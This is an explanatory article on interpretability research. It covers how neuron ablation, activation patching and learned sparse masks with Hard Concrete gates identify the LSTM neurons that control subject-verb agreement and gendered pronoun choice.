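# Sparse interventions with differentiable masking: finding the neurons that control a language model's grammar and pronouns

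## How neurons were tied to grammar one at a time, 2019 to 2021

Sparse intervention with differentiable masking is a method for finding the few neurons in a language model that control a particular word choice. In the sentence "The kid behind the tree avoids", for example, it finds a handful of neurons that make the model favour "avoid" over "avoids" when their values are overwritten. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, tested it on subject-verb agreement in number and on the choice between "he" and "she" after the name of a profession. The work belongs to interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. It followed several years of experiments in which researchers changed neurons, mostly one at a time, and measured the effect on the model's grammar.

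### The model and the agreement test

A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. After "the boys near the car", for example, it gives one probability to "greet" and another to "greets". Training adjusts the model's internal weights so that the words that actually come next in a large body of text receive higher probabilities, without any explicit instruction about what a subject or a plural is.

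The early experiments on grammar neurons used an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a design from 1997 that reads a sentence one word at a time. At each word an LSTM layer outputs a list of numbers, its hidden state, and each number in that list is a neuron, or unit. Behind each neuron lies a cell, a number that the layer carries along from word to word as its memory. Three gates, each a value between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every word, control the cell:

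- new cell value = forget gate × old cell value + input gate × candidate value
- neuron = output gate × tanh(new cell value)

When the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, a cell keeps its content no matter how many words follow. The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so the neuron's value stays in that range.

Most of what follows is about one English LSTM, which Gulordava and colleagues trained on Wikipedia and released in 2018. It has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and two layers of 650 neurons each, 1,300 in all.

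The standard test of a language model's grammar goes back to Linzen and colleagues in 2016. The researcher feeds in a sentence up to the verb and compares the probabilities the model gives to the singular and plural verb forms. "The boys near the car greet" is a hard case because the noun closest to the verb is singular, so a model that simply matched the verb to the last noun would give "greets" the higher probability. Random guessing scores 50%. LSTMs score far higher, but a good score doesn't show whether the network has learned something about sentence structure or only a shortcut that usually works.

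### Why a probe was not enough

Researchers had to look inside the networks to settle such questions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people first inspected neurons in recurrent networks (the family that includes LSTMs) by hand, and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used a more systematic tool, the probe, to build a large catalogue of the information present in neuron values. A probe is a separate classifier, usually a simple one. The researcher runs many sentences through the language model, records the neuron values, and trains the probe to predict some property from them, such as whether the subject is plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the neuron values contain that information.

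A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) attributes this problem to how the two are trained. Researchers train the language model first and freeze it, then train the probe on a different task, and the probe never affects the model's predictions. Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task, and found that probes could still learn to predict it.

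An intervention tests directly whether a model uses a property, by overwriting some neuron values while the model runs and checking whether its output changes. The first interventions of this kind still relied on probes. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's hidden states, and the model then did better on agreement sentences. They concluded that probes can find features the model uses. Elazar and colleagues (2021) deleted properties such as part of speech by repeatedly training linear probes and removing whatever each one had found. They found that a property a probe could read easily sometimes mattered little for predicting words. Both results can hold if models use only some of what they encode, but then each property needs its own test. Changing a whole hidden state also doesn't show which of its neurons carry the property.

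### Zeroing 1,300 neurons in turn

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied neurons individually. They generated sentences from templates of increasing difficulty, 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns, and tested the intact network on them. They then repeated the test for each of the network's 1,300 neurons, holding that neuron at zero. Fixing a component at zero or another constant to remove its contribution is called ablation.

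Two neurons stood out, number 776 and number 988.

| Sentence pattern | Neuron at zero | Accuracy, intact network | Accuracy after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car greet | 776 | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| the boy near the cars greets | 988 | 87.2% | 54.2% |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 776 | 99.2% | 63.7% |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 988 | 91.2% | 54.0% |
| the boys near the cars greet | 776 | 99.0% | 78.3% |
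| the boys openly and deliberately greet | 776 | 99.3% | 79.2% |
| the boy openly and deliberately greets | 988 | 98.7% | 82% |

Zeroing neuron 776 sharply reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural, and zeroing neuron 988 did so only when it was singular, so Lakretz and colleagues named them the plural unit and the singular unit. Zeroing no other neuron consistently reduced accuracy to chance on the hard sentences. Both units are in the second layer (neurons 651 to 1,300), which feeds the output directly, so they are well placed to influence the choice between two verb forms. Their outgoing weights have opposite effects on singular and plural verbs.

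On easy sentences, however, such as "the boy greets" or the same sentence with one or two adverbs before the verb, zeroing either unit 776 or unit 988 lowered accuracy by less than ten points, so the network had to be getting the subject's number from somewhere else. A linear classifier trained on all the other neurons could still decode that number for several words after the subject, until the next noun appeared and its number replaced the subject's. The team identified ten such short-range neurons in the second layer by their outgoing weights to singular and plural verbs. When they zeroed all ten together, accuracy on the easy sentences fell significantly more than it did for 1,000 random sets of the same size. None of the ten had stood out when zeroed alone. Ablating neurons one at a time will always miss those whose work others duplicate.

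The study also worked out how the two long-range neurons, 776 and 988, hold on to their information. In the singular neuron, the input gate opens at a singular subject and closes before the second noun, while the forget gate stays high until the verb. To find what controls the timing of these gates, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted, from the activity of all the neurons, how deeply each word was nested in the sentence's grammatical structure. Neuron 1150 had one of the largest weights. Its activity rises between the subject and the verb and drops right after. Its connections to the forget gates of 776 and 988 are strongly positive (8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight), and those to their input gates are strongly negative (16.2 and 7.2 below). While 1150 is active, it therefore drives both neurons to keep the information they hold and admit nothing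 new.

The case for neurons 776 and 988 is strong because the ablations, gate recordings and output weights all agree. The evidence for neuron 1150 is less direct, consisting of its activity, its connection weights, and an ablation that removed the whole group of syntax-related neurons at once. The one-by-one search had not singled it out.

### Twenty Italian networks

The 2019 team had already reproduced its key findings in retrained versions of the English network, but a mechanism this sparse might still have been peculiar to English or to grammatical number. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues extended the test to Italian in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020, published in *Cognition* in 2021). They took Gulordava's Italian LSTM and trained nineteen more on the same text, each from different random starting weights. Italian adjectives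 agree with their noun in gender as well as number, so in "il bambino accanto alla madre è bello" ("the boy near the mother is pretty"), "bello" has to be masculine despite the feminine noun in between.

This time the researchers also zeroed neurons in groups. They ranked the 1,300 neurons by how much damage it did to zero each one alone, then zeroed the top one, the top two, and so on up to ten. With the top three zeroed, average accuracy on gender agreement was near chance, at 56% for masculine subjects with a feminine noun in between and 52% for the reverse. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, number agreement fell to chance in all twenty networks after fewer than four neurons were zeroed, and after two on average.

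As the researchers zeroed more neurons, number accuracy on those plural sentences fell below chance (50%), so the networks gave the singular form most of the time. Lakretz and colleagues interpreted this as a built-in default towards the singular, with the sparse mechanism mainly signalling plurals. They found no such default for gender.

### Swapping values in from another sentence

Researchers can also set a neuron to values other than zero. In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues replaced a neuron's value with the one it had when the model read a second sentence. They studied versions of GPT-2, which is a transformer, the architecture that has since replaced the LSTM in language modelling.

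Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has an effect of its own. The direct effect is the drug's effect when aspirin-taking is held fixed, and the indirect effect is the part that comes through the aspirin. In a language model, the change of treatment is an edit to the text, and the intermediate step is a neuron.

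The longer version of the paper, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), includes a worked example. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that" the figures are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect of the edit is the proportional change in that ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or roughly 93. To find how much of this passes through a given neuron, Vig and colleagues proceeded as follows:

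1. Run the model on "The man said that" and record the neuron's value at the word "man".
2. Run the model on "The nurse said that", but write the recorded value into that neuron at the word "nurse".
3. Compute the ratio of "he" to "she" again. Its proportional change is the neuron's indirect effect.

To measure the direct effect, Vig and colleagues did the reverse, feeding in the edited sentence while holding the neuron at its original value. Across 2,873 sentences built from 17 templates and 169 professions, they found that swapping about 4% of the neurons had, on average, as much effect as swapping all of them. Most of that 4% were in the word embeddings (the vectors that represent the input words) and the first hidden layer.

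De Cao and colleagues describe Vig and colleagues' study and the two on agreement as setting neurons to zero one by one. The agreement studies did this, but Vig and colleagues never used zero as the replacement value in these neuron experiments.

This procedure, now called activation patching, replaces a component's value on one input with the value it takes on another. The second input, known as the counterfactual input, is chosen to require a different answer. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, cite Vig and colleagues among the sources of the technique, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) also cites work by Geiger and colleagues from the same year as Vig's. Researchers apply the technique to single neurons, attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words) and whole layers.

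### Two obstacles

The first problem De Cao and colleagues set out to solve is that setting a neuron to zero may not turn it off. In Gulordava's Italian network, the most important number neuron, 815, is two-sided, meaning its cell value is negative for a singular subject and positive for a plural one. Zero lies between the two, so zeroing the neuron erases the subject's number without switching it to the other. The English singular unit is one-sided. Its cell goes strongly negative for a singular subject, and its input gate opens only for singulars, so zero is closer to "off". Nineteen of the twenty Italian networks had a long-range number neuron, which was two-sided in seven of them and one-sided in the rest. Someone who zeroes an unfamiliar neuron cannot know beforehand which kind it is.

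This problem matters more in some cases than in others. Li and Subramani ablated transformer components by setting them to zero, then repeated the ablations with each component's average value and reached the same conclusions. Patching avoids the problem because it uses values from a real run of the model, but it needs a suitable second sentence for every test sentence, and the inserted value changes from pair to pair.

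The other obstacle is the number of possible groups. Both the Italian study and Vig and colleagues tested groups of neurons, so De Cao and colleagues' description of the earlier techniques as "restricted to detecting single neurons" is a little too strong. But those groups were assembled from individual scores. Ranking neurons individually takes only 1,300 tests, but it can miss neurons that matter together and hardly at all alone, as the short-range number neurons did.

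Testing every group of neurons is impractical. 1,300 neurons can form about 1.2 × 10¹¹ different sets of up to four. De Cao and colleagues give a figure of over 10¹², which is consistent with counting each ordering of the same neurons separately (about 2.8 × 10¹²). Even with the smaller number, a computer that tested a thousand sets per second would need almost four years, and each test requires running the model on many sentences. De Cao and colleagues instead used gradient descent to learn both a mask that selects neurons and the values to write into them.

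## The 2021 method: learning which neurons to change and what to set them to

The method grew out of two earlier pieces of work, one on shrinking neural networks and one on explaining their decisions. In *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) tried to remove as much of a network as possible during training. They multiplied each weight by a gate, a number that is 0 when the weight is absent and 1 when it is present, and penalized the number of gates that were not 0. This is called an L0 penalty. The better-known L1 penalty grows with the size of each weight, so it also shrinks the weights that stay. An L0 penalty is the same for a weight of 0.1 as for a weight of 10. In their experiments, all the weights leaving a neuron shared one gate. The method reduced a digit-recognition network from 784 inputs and layers of 300 and 100 neurons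 to 219 inputs and layers of 214 and 100 neurons, with an error rate of 1.4%.

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, used the same gates to find which input words a trained model needs. Their method, DiffMask, doesn't change the model's weights. A small extra network takes the model's hidden states as input and outputs, for each word, 1 to keep it or 0 to mask it. DiffMask replaces a masked word's vector with a learned vector rather than zeros. Training masks as many words as possible while keeping the model's output within a set distance of the original.

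The extra network was meant to prevent what the 2020 paper calls hindsight bias. Suppose a model consistently gives the right answer when asked whether a sequence of digits contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest input that preserves the answer will return a single 8, although the model must have counted both digits. The extra network has to predict the mask from the hidden states, using the same weights for every example, which makes it much harder to exploit shortcuts that work only for individual examples.

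The 2021 method masks neurons instead of words and does not need DiffMask's extra network. De Cao and colleagues learn a single mask for a whole dataset, so the same neurons receive the same new values in every sentence. This favours changes that work across thousands of sentences over changes that work for only one. DiffMask keeps as few words as possible while holding the output steady, whereas the neuron method pushes the output towards a different word while limiting the number of neurons it changes. A 1 in the mask therefore means "change this neuron", but in DiffMask it means "keep this word".

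### Overwriting the state

Let h be the LSTM's hidden state at some word, a list of 1,300 neuron values. The mask m and the replacement values b are lists of the same length. The altered state is

ĥ = (1 − m) ⊙ h + m ⊙ b

where ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. A neuron with a mask entry of 0 keeps its value, and a neuron with a mask entry of 1 takes its value from b. The LSTM then reads the rest of the sentence starting from ĥ. De Cao and colleagues call b the "baseline". Because b is the same for every sentence, the method needs no counterfactual input.

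To learn m and b, the method needs a number that falls as the intervention gets better. For each sentence, let d be the verb form to which the untouched model gives the higher probability, and t the other form. It makes no difference which of them is grammatical. The loss is the ratio of their probabilities after the intervention:

loss = p(d) / p(t)

Before any intervention the ratio is above 1 by definition, and the intervention succeeds on a sentence if it brings the ratio below 1.

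In a toy example with invented numbers, an LSTM has three neurons and the intervention happens at the last word before the verb, so the neurons feed the output directly. The logarithm of p(d)/p(t) is then a weighted sum of the neuron values plus a constant. Here the weights are 1.5, −0.4 and 0.6, and the constant is zero.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Weighted sum | p(d)/p(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
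| Original state h | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.70 | 5.47 |
| Neuron 1 set to zero | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| Mask (1, 0, 0), replacement value −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.85 | 0.43 |

Setting neuron 1 to zero weakens the preference for d, but setting it to −0.9 reverses the preference. Gradient descent can find such a value because the ratio keeps falling as b decreases from zero.

The method adds up the ratios over all training sentences. The slope of a ratio with respect to the gap in log-probability between the two words equals the ratio itself, so a sentence with a ratio of 5 has ten times as much effect on updates to the mask and the values as one with a ratio of 0.5. Most of the effect comes from sentences that the intervention has not yet flipped.

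A constant replacement value can shift the model's output in only one direction. A value that makes a singular subject look plural does nothing useful when the subject is already plural. De Cao and colleagues therefore train two interventions for each task, each with its own mask and values. For agreement, one turns plural verbs into singular ones and the other does the reverse. For pronouns, one leads to "he" and the other to "she".

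### Limiting the number of neurons

Without a limit, the easiest way to lower the ratio would be to overwrite hundreds of neurons. Write C₀(m) for the number of non-zero entries in the mask. The problem is then to minimise the summed ratios subject to C₀(m) ≤ α, where the researcher picks α in advance. Since gradient descent does not handle hard limits directly, De Cao and colleagues fold the limit into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative:

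maximise over λ, minimise over m and b: (sum of the ratios) + λ (C₀(m) − α)

Training adjusts m and b to lower this quantity while adjusting λ to raise it. When the mask has too many non-zero entries, the bracket is positive and λ grows, which increases the penalty for each extra neuron. Once the count is below the limit, λ shrinks. Louizos and colleagues instead set the weight of their penalty by hand, which gives no direct control over how many gates stay non-zero.

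The 2022 paper is inconsistent about α. It defines α as a number between 0 and 1 but C₀ as a count, and limiting a count to 0.02 would rule out even one neuron. The paper's comparison with another method, integrated gradients, makes the intended meaning fairly clear. It pairs α values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 with 7, 13 and 26 neurons, which are those fractions of 1,300. On this reading, α = 0.02 allows at most 26 neurons.

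### Why a binary mask cannot be trained directly

Gradient descent adjusts a parameter based on how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. A mask entry that can only be 0 or 1 can't move slightly. If a threshold on an underlying number decides the entry, a small change to that number almost never changes the entry, so the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist. The count C₀ has the same problem.

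The usual remedy is to make the mask random. Each entry is 1 with probability π and 0 otherwise, and the aim is to minimise the average loss over these random masks. This average changes smoothly with the probabilities. But 1,300 entries allow 2¹³⁰⁰ different masks, so one can only estimate the average and its gradient from samples.

REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992 and which also goes by the name of score function estimation, does this with one identity. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and so

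gradient of the average of f(m) = average of [f(m) × gradient of log p(m)]

where f(m) is the loss under mask m. If each π is the sigmoid of a parameter γ, meaning π = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)), the gradient of the logarithm works out as m − π. The recipe is to draw a mask, run the LSTM with it, and use the loss times (m − π) as the estimate for each neuron. It never needs the slope of the loss itself, and over many draws the estimates average out to the true gradient.

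Individual estimates can be far off, however. Suppose the loss is 100 whatever the mask, so the true gradient is zero. With π at 0.5, every estimate is either +50 or −50. Subtracting a baseline from the loss fixes this case without changing the average estimate, and *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) recommends it as standard practice. The baseline here is a constant, such as the running average of the loss, and is unrelated to the replacement values. Even with a baseline, a single loss value multiplies the estimates for all 1,300 neurons, so each neuron's estimate also depends on the mask values drawn for the others. Mohamed and colleagues show that when the loss is a sum of many terms, the variance can grow with the square of their number.

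### Hard Concrete gates

Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, took another route. One can produce a biased coin flip by drawing a random number u between 0 and 1, computing log u − log(1 − u) + γ, and returning 1 if the result is positive. The randomness then sits entirely in u, and only the final threshold blocks the gradient. Maddison and colleagues replaced the threshold with a sigmoid, which has a slope everywhere. Its output never quite reaches 0 or 1, though, so with these gates alone every neuron would be slightly overwritten throughout training. Louizos and colleagues fixed this by stretching the output and clipping it, and called the result the Hard Concrete distribution. To sample a gate z:

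1. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + γ) / τ), where σ is the sigmoid.
3. Stretch: s̄ = s (r − l) + l, with l a little below 0 and r a little above 1.
4. Clip: z = min(1, max(0, s̄)).

Training adjusts a separate location γ for each neuron. The temperature τ stays fixed, and lower values push the samples closer to 0 or 1. Louizos and colleagues used l = −0.1, r = 1.1 and τ = 2/3. With these settings and γ = 0, a draw of u = 0.1 gives s = 0.036 and s̄ = −0.057, which clips to exactly 0. A draw of u = 0.3 gives a gate of 0.16, and a draw of u = 0.95 gives s̄ = 1.09, which clips to exactly 1.

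When a gate's value is strictly between 0 and 1, the gradient of the loss can be backpropagated through the LSTM and the altered state to that neuron's γ. Each neuron therefore gets its own gradient instead of a share in a common score. No gradient passes through a gate that is clipped to 0 or 1, but another draw of u may well put its value between them.

The count needs no sampling at all, because the chance that a gate is non-zero has a formula. The gate is above 0 when s exceeds −l/(r − l), which happens with probability

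P(z ≠ 0) = σ(γ − τ log(−l/r))

For the settings above, τ log(−l/r) is about −1.6, so a gate with γ = −3 is non-zero with probability σ(−1.4), or about 0.20, and a gate with γ = 0 is non-zero with probability σ(1.6), or about 0.83. Summing this probability over all neurons gives the expected number of non-zero gates, which replaces C₀ in training. The probability that a gate is exactly 1 can be calculated the same way.

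| γ | Exactly 0 | Between 0 and 1 | Exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.0005 |
| −3 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

The expected count can differ a good deal from the number of neurons finally selected. If all 1,300 gates had γ = −6, each gate would almost always be zero, but the expected count would still be about 16. A ceiling of 26 may therefore allow far fewer than 26 neurons that are reliably on.

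Equation 9 of the 2022 paper swaps l and r in the stretching step, giving s (l − r) + r. With that formula, a high s produces a gate of 0 and a low s produces a gate of 1, which contradicts the paper's statement that a positive location skews the gate towards 1. The appendix of the DiffMask paper has the same error. Louizos and colleagues give the correct formula, shown in step 3, as does *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Implementing the swapped formula alongside the correct formula for the count would be worse than a relabelling, because the penalty would then switch neurons on.

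De Cao and colleagues had direct evidence for preferring Hard Concrete gates to REINFORCE. In the DiffMask experiments, they used a small sentiment classifier and sentences of up to 25 words, short enough to find the smallest sufficient set of words by exhaustive search. The gates reached an optimal solution for 33% of the sentences, against 9% for REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline. The gates still missed the optimum for most sentences, and exhaustive search is infeasible with 1,300 neurons, so researchers cannot use it to check how close a learned mask comes.

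The 2022 paper also says that the gates allow gradient estimates "without introducing biases". This is true for the relaxed problem, in which a gate may take values such as 0.4. For strictly binary masks, Maddison and colleagues describe the gradients from their relaxation as low in variance but biased. He and Wu (2026), in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*, note that lowering the temperature reduces the bias but can raise the variance. Their estimator keeps exact discrete samples, but it is unbiased only when the loss is a polynomial of limited degree.

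### From random gates to a fixed mask

After training, De Cao and colleagues set each mask entry to 1 if its expected value is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. With symmetric settings such as −0.1 and 1.1, this keeps only the neurons whose γ is positive.

Rounding the gates to 0 or 1 can do damage if training has relied on intermediate values. In the three-neuron example, a mask value of 0.5 would mix the old value 0.8 with the new value −0.9 to give −0.05, leaving the ratio at about 1.5. Training might compensate by using a more extreme replacement value or by partly changing several neurons, but either solution could fail after rounding. A second constraint therefore limits the expected number of gates strictly between 0 and 1 to at most β, a small number chosen in advance. Training can satisfy this constraint by moving the gates' γ values away from 0 in either direction, as the table shows.

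This constraint is hard to reconcile with a remark elsewhere in the paper that the authors modified the distribution so that only 0, and not 1, has positive probability. The same remark appears in the DiffMask appendix, where it fits the settings l = −0.2 and r = 1.0, because a gate stretched no further than 1 never reaches exactly 1. With such gates, however, every non-zero value would lie between 0 and 1, so the second constraint would repeat the first. The second constraint has a separate effect only if r is above 1. The 2022 paper gives no values for l, r or τ.

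### Protecting the other predictions

The ratio involves only two words out of 50,000. An intervention could bring it below 1 by making both verb forms almost impossible and some unrelated word likely, or by spoiling the predictions later in the sentence. De Cao and colleagues wanted neurons that control number or gender and have no other discernible role, so they added a penalty for changing anything else. It uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero when the two are identical:

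KL term = (1/T) × sum over the T words of KL(original prediction ‖ prediction with the intervention)

They add this term to the objective with a weight of 1.0. The average includes every position, even the verb's. The intervention is supposed to change the prediction there, so at that position the term works slightly against the ratio. The average also covers only the sentences in the dataset, so a neuron that matters for quotation marks or dates could pass the test because those sentences contain neither.

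The LSTM's weights stay frozen. For each direction, training adjusts 1,300 locations, 1,300 replacement values, and the multipliers for the two constraints.

### One word or every word

The researcher still has to decide where in the sentence to intervene. A single-step intervention changes the hidden state at one word. De Cao and colleagues choose the subject, such as "kid" in "The kid behind the tree avoids", or the name of the profession in the pronoun task. An every-step intervention applies the same mask and values at each word before the predicted one, which in this example means all five words before "avoids". Lakretz and colleagues' ablations were every-step interventions that set neurons to zero.

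The two interventions test different parts of the mechanism. An every-step intervention still holds the chosen neurons at their new values when the model predicts the verb, so the search can pick neurons that feed the output directly. A single-step intervention at "kid" can affect the verb only through what the LSTM carries forward over the next three words. It overwrites a neuron's value but not the underlying cell, and at "behind" the LSTM recomputes the neuron from that cell. The new value can have a lasting effect only through the gates and candidate values that read it at the next word and update the cells. A neuron that stores number over a long distance, like 776, is therefore an obvious target for an every-step intervention, while a single-step search favours neurons that help write the number into memory.

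## What the method found in an LSTM, 2021 to 2022

De Cao and colleagues ran both kinds of intervention on Gulordava's English LSTM. Lakretz and colleagues had already identified neurons 776 and 988 in that network as number neurons, so the learned masks could be compared with them.

### Sentences and scoring

For agreement, De Cao's team reused Lakretz's template sentences, 11,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The templates use a small vocabulary, including 20 nouns for subjects and objects, 15 verbs and 10 adverbs. Some sentences have only adverbs between the subject and verb ("The friend probably confuses"), while others have a phrase ("The kid behind the tree avoids"). For pronouns, the team split the 2,873 profession sentences of Vig and colleagues into 2,673 for training and 200 for testing. A typical one is "The ranger yelled because", which the LSTM continues with "he" or "she".

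The test sentences are mostly new combinations of words seen in training. Each profession appears in 17 sentences, and the pronoun test set has 200 sentences, which is not a multiple of 17, so at least one profession in the test set must also appear in training. High accuracy therefore shows that an intervention works across many sentences of the same kind, but it is little evidence that the intervention works on other constructions.

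The score is intervention accuracy, the share of test sentences in which the intervention makes the initially less likely of two words the more likely one. The unmodified model scores 0% by definition, so 50% is not chance level. Every reversal counts equally, whether the model's original preference was 51:49 or 90:10.

| Task | Intervention | KL term | Accuracy | Neurons | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
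| Agreement | single-step | no | 90.9% | 5.7 | 0.034 |
| Agreement | single-step | yes | 91.5% | 5.7 | 0.035 |
| Agreement | every-step | no | 96.8% | 2.0 | 0.131 |
| Agreement | every-step | yes | 95.8% | 2.0 | 0.084 |
| Pronouns | single-step | no | 93.1% | 5.4 | 0.009 |
| Pronouns | single-step | yes | 93.9% | 5.3 | 0.009 |
| Pronouns | every-step | no | 98.3% | 3.4 | 0.176 |
| Pronouns | every-step | yes | 99.9% | 3.0 | 0.117 |

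Changing five or six of the 1,300 neurons at one word is enough to reverse more than nine in ten choices, and changing two or three reverses even more if they keep their new values up to the verb or pronoun. De Cao and colleagues say they used under 0.41% of the neurons, which fits 5.3 neurons but not 5.7 (0.44%). The numbers are averages over repeated runs. The caption of their results table gives three runs per setting, but three whole numbers cannot average 5.4 or 3.4, and the lists of neurons refer to ten runs.

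The team also trained five new LSTMs with the same architecture from different random starting weights, and ran the single-step search three times on each. Accuracy averaged 88.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and the search used 4.7 neurons on average. Small sufficient groups therefore appear in more than one trained network. The paper doesn't specify the task for this test or whether the neurons again came mainly from one layer.

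### Neurons that change the number at the subject

In ten single-step runs on agreement, the search chose the following neurons. The values are averages of the learned replacement values.

| Neuron | Layer | Share of runs | Value for singular to plural | Value for plural to singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 1 | 100% | −0.96 | 0.99 |
| 93 | 1 | 100% | 0.95 | −0.84 |
| 498 | 1 | 100% | 0.98 | −0.96 |
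| 630 | 1 | 100% | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| 571 | 1 | 80% | −0.99 | 0.93 |
| 357 | 1 | 40% | −0.99 | 0.87 |
| 243 | 1 | 20% | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| 776 | 2 | 20% | −0.81 | 0.96 |
| 988 | 2 | 10% | 1.00 | −0.99 |

In the original, the two columns of values are headed "Singular" and "Plural", with no explanation of whether these are the verb forms before or after the intervention. Earlier work on this network makes it fairly clear that they are the forms the model starts from. Lakretz and colleagues found that neuron 776 is negative for plural subjects and neuron 988 is negative for singular ones. The value for 776 under "Singular" is −0.81, so it must push a singular sentence towards the plural. The value for 988 under "Plural" is −0.99, which must push a plural sentence towards the singular.

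Most of these neurons take opposite values in the two directions, as a switch for number would. An exception is neuron 630, whose value for turning plural into singular averages only 0.11 and varies considerably between runs, so it may matter mainly for turning singular into plural. Each direction has its own mask, but the paper reports only one figure per neuron for the share of runs in which the search chose it, so it is unclear whether each neuron was chosen in both directions.

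The four neurons present in every run all belong to the first layer by Lakretz's numbering, as does neuron 571, whereas the known number neurons 776 and 988 rarely appear. Plots of individual sentences show that the LSTM cannot be storing number in the chosen neurons. In "The kid behind the tree avoids", the overwritten neurons differ sharply from their normal values at "kid" and hardly at all afterwards, yet the verb four words later still changes number. De Cao and colleagues hypothesize that the model stores number in other neurons or in its cells, and that the neurons they found start that storage.

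Something other than the overwritten neurons almost certainly carries the change to the verb. It is less clear whether the LSTM ordinarily uses these neurons to write the grammatical number, because the experiment forces them to chosen values. Recording the cell of neuron 776 after a change at "kid" would show whether it moves to its plural value, but the paper doesn't include this measurement.

### Neurons that hold the number up to the verb

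The every-step search on agreement selected the same two neurons, 79 and 776, in all ten runs. Their values are −0.76 and −0.99 for singular to plural, and both are 0.99 for plural to singular. The search did not use the 2019 results, so its selection of neuron 776 from among 1,300 is good independent support for them.

The method did not select neuron 988, the singular unit of the 2019 study, possibly because of how it is connected to neuron 776. Lakretz and colleagues found that each neuron has positive connections to the other's input and forget gates, and that those from 776 to 988 are unusually strong. Both neurons are normally negative between subject and verb, so when one is active it tends to close the other's gates. Holding 776 at −0.99 would then signal a plural and also keep 988 from storing a singular. Adding 988 would therefore help little, and the search was limited in how many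 neurons it could select.

For pronouns, all ten single-step runs selected neurons 193, 208, 288, 456 and 563. Two runs also selected 455, and one selected 513. All seven neurons are in the first layer. The every-step runs always selected 288, 456 and 1184, which is in the second layer. So in both tasks, the every-step search kept one or two of the first-layer neurons and added one closer to the output. No neuron was selected for both agreement and pronouns.

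### Comparison with other searches

De Cao's team compared three ways of finding neurons for a single-step intervention. The accuracy and neuron count reported for the new method match those in its agreement results.

| Method | α | Accuracy | Neurons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete gates | 0.02 | 91.5% | 5.7 | 0.5 hours |
| REINFORCE | 0.02 | 87.6% | 6.0 | 3.6 hours |
| REINFORCE | 0.05 | 100% | 20.0 | 5.2 hours |
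| Integrated gradients | 0.005 | 22.5% | 7 | not given |
| Integrated gradients | 0.01 | 28.1% | 13 | not given |
| Integrated gradients | 0.02 | 31.5% | 26 | not given |

At the same limit of α = 0.02, the gates were about four points more accurate than REINFORCE, used slightly fewer neurons and took a seventh of the time. De Cao and colleagues write that REINFORCE always ends up with more neurons and lower accuracy. Their table contradicts the claim about accuracy, since REINFORCE flipped every test sentence when it used 20 neurons. They give no result for the gates at α = 0.05, so it's unknown whether the gates would also reach 100% with a looser limit, or how many neurons they would need.

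The comparison with integrated gradients is harder to interpret. That method, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, moves a component from a reference value to its actual value in small steps and adds up the gradient of the output along the way. De Cao's team ranked neurons by this score and set the top ones to zero, whereas the new method selected both the neurons and their replacement values. Since zeroing a neuron can weaken a preference without reversing it, integrated gradients could have picked good neurons and still scored badly. Learning replacement values for its top seven neurons, or zeroing the neurons that the gates found, would have helped separate the effect of the choice of neurons from the effect of the values.

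The paper also lacks the reverse check, in which the researchers would pick five or six neurons at random, learn the best values for them and count the flips. If random first-layer neurons with learned values reversed 60% of the answers, most of the method's success would come from the freedom to set values, and the choice of neurons would matter much less than the 91.5% result suggests. The low score of integrated gradients cannot rule this out.

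### Two versions of the results

De Cao's team posted the first version of the paper in December 2021, a year before the workshop version. Both versions use the same numbers of sentences, but their results differ.

| | December 2021 | December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step accuracy, agreement | 88.8% | 91.5% |
| Single-step accuracy, pronouns | 95.8% | 93.9% |
| Every-step agreement runs that chose 988 | 44% | none |
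| Neurons in all single-step pronoun runs | 288, 456, 563 | 193, 208, 288, 456, 563 |
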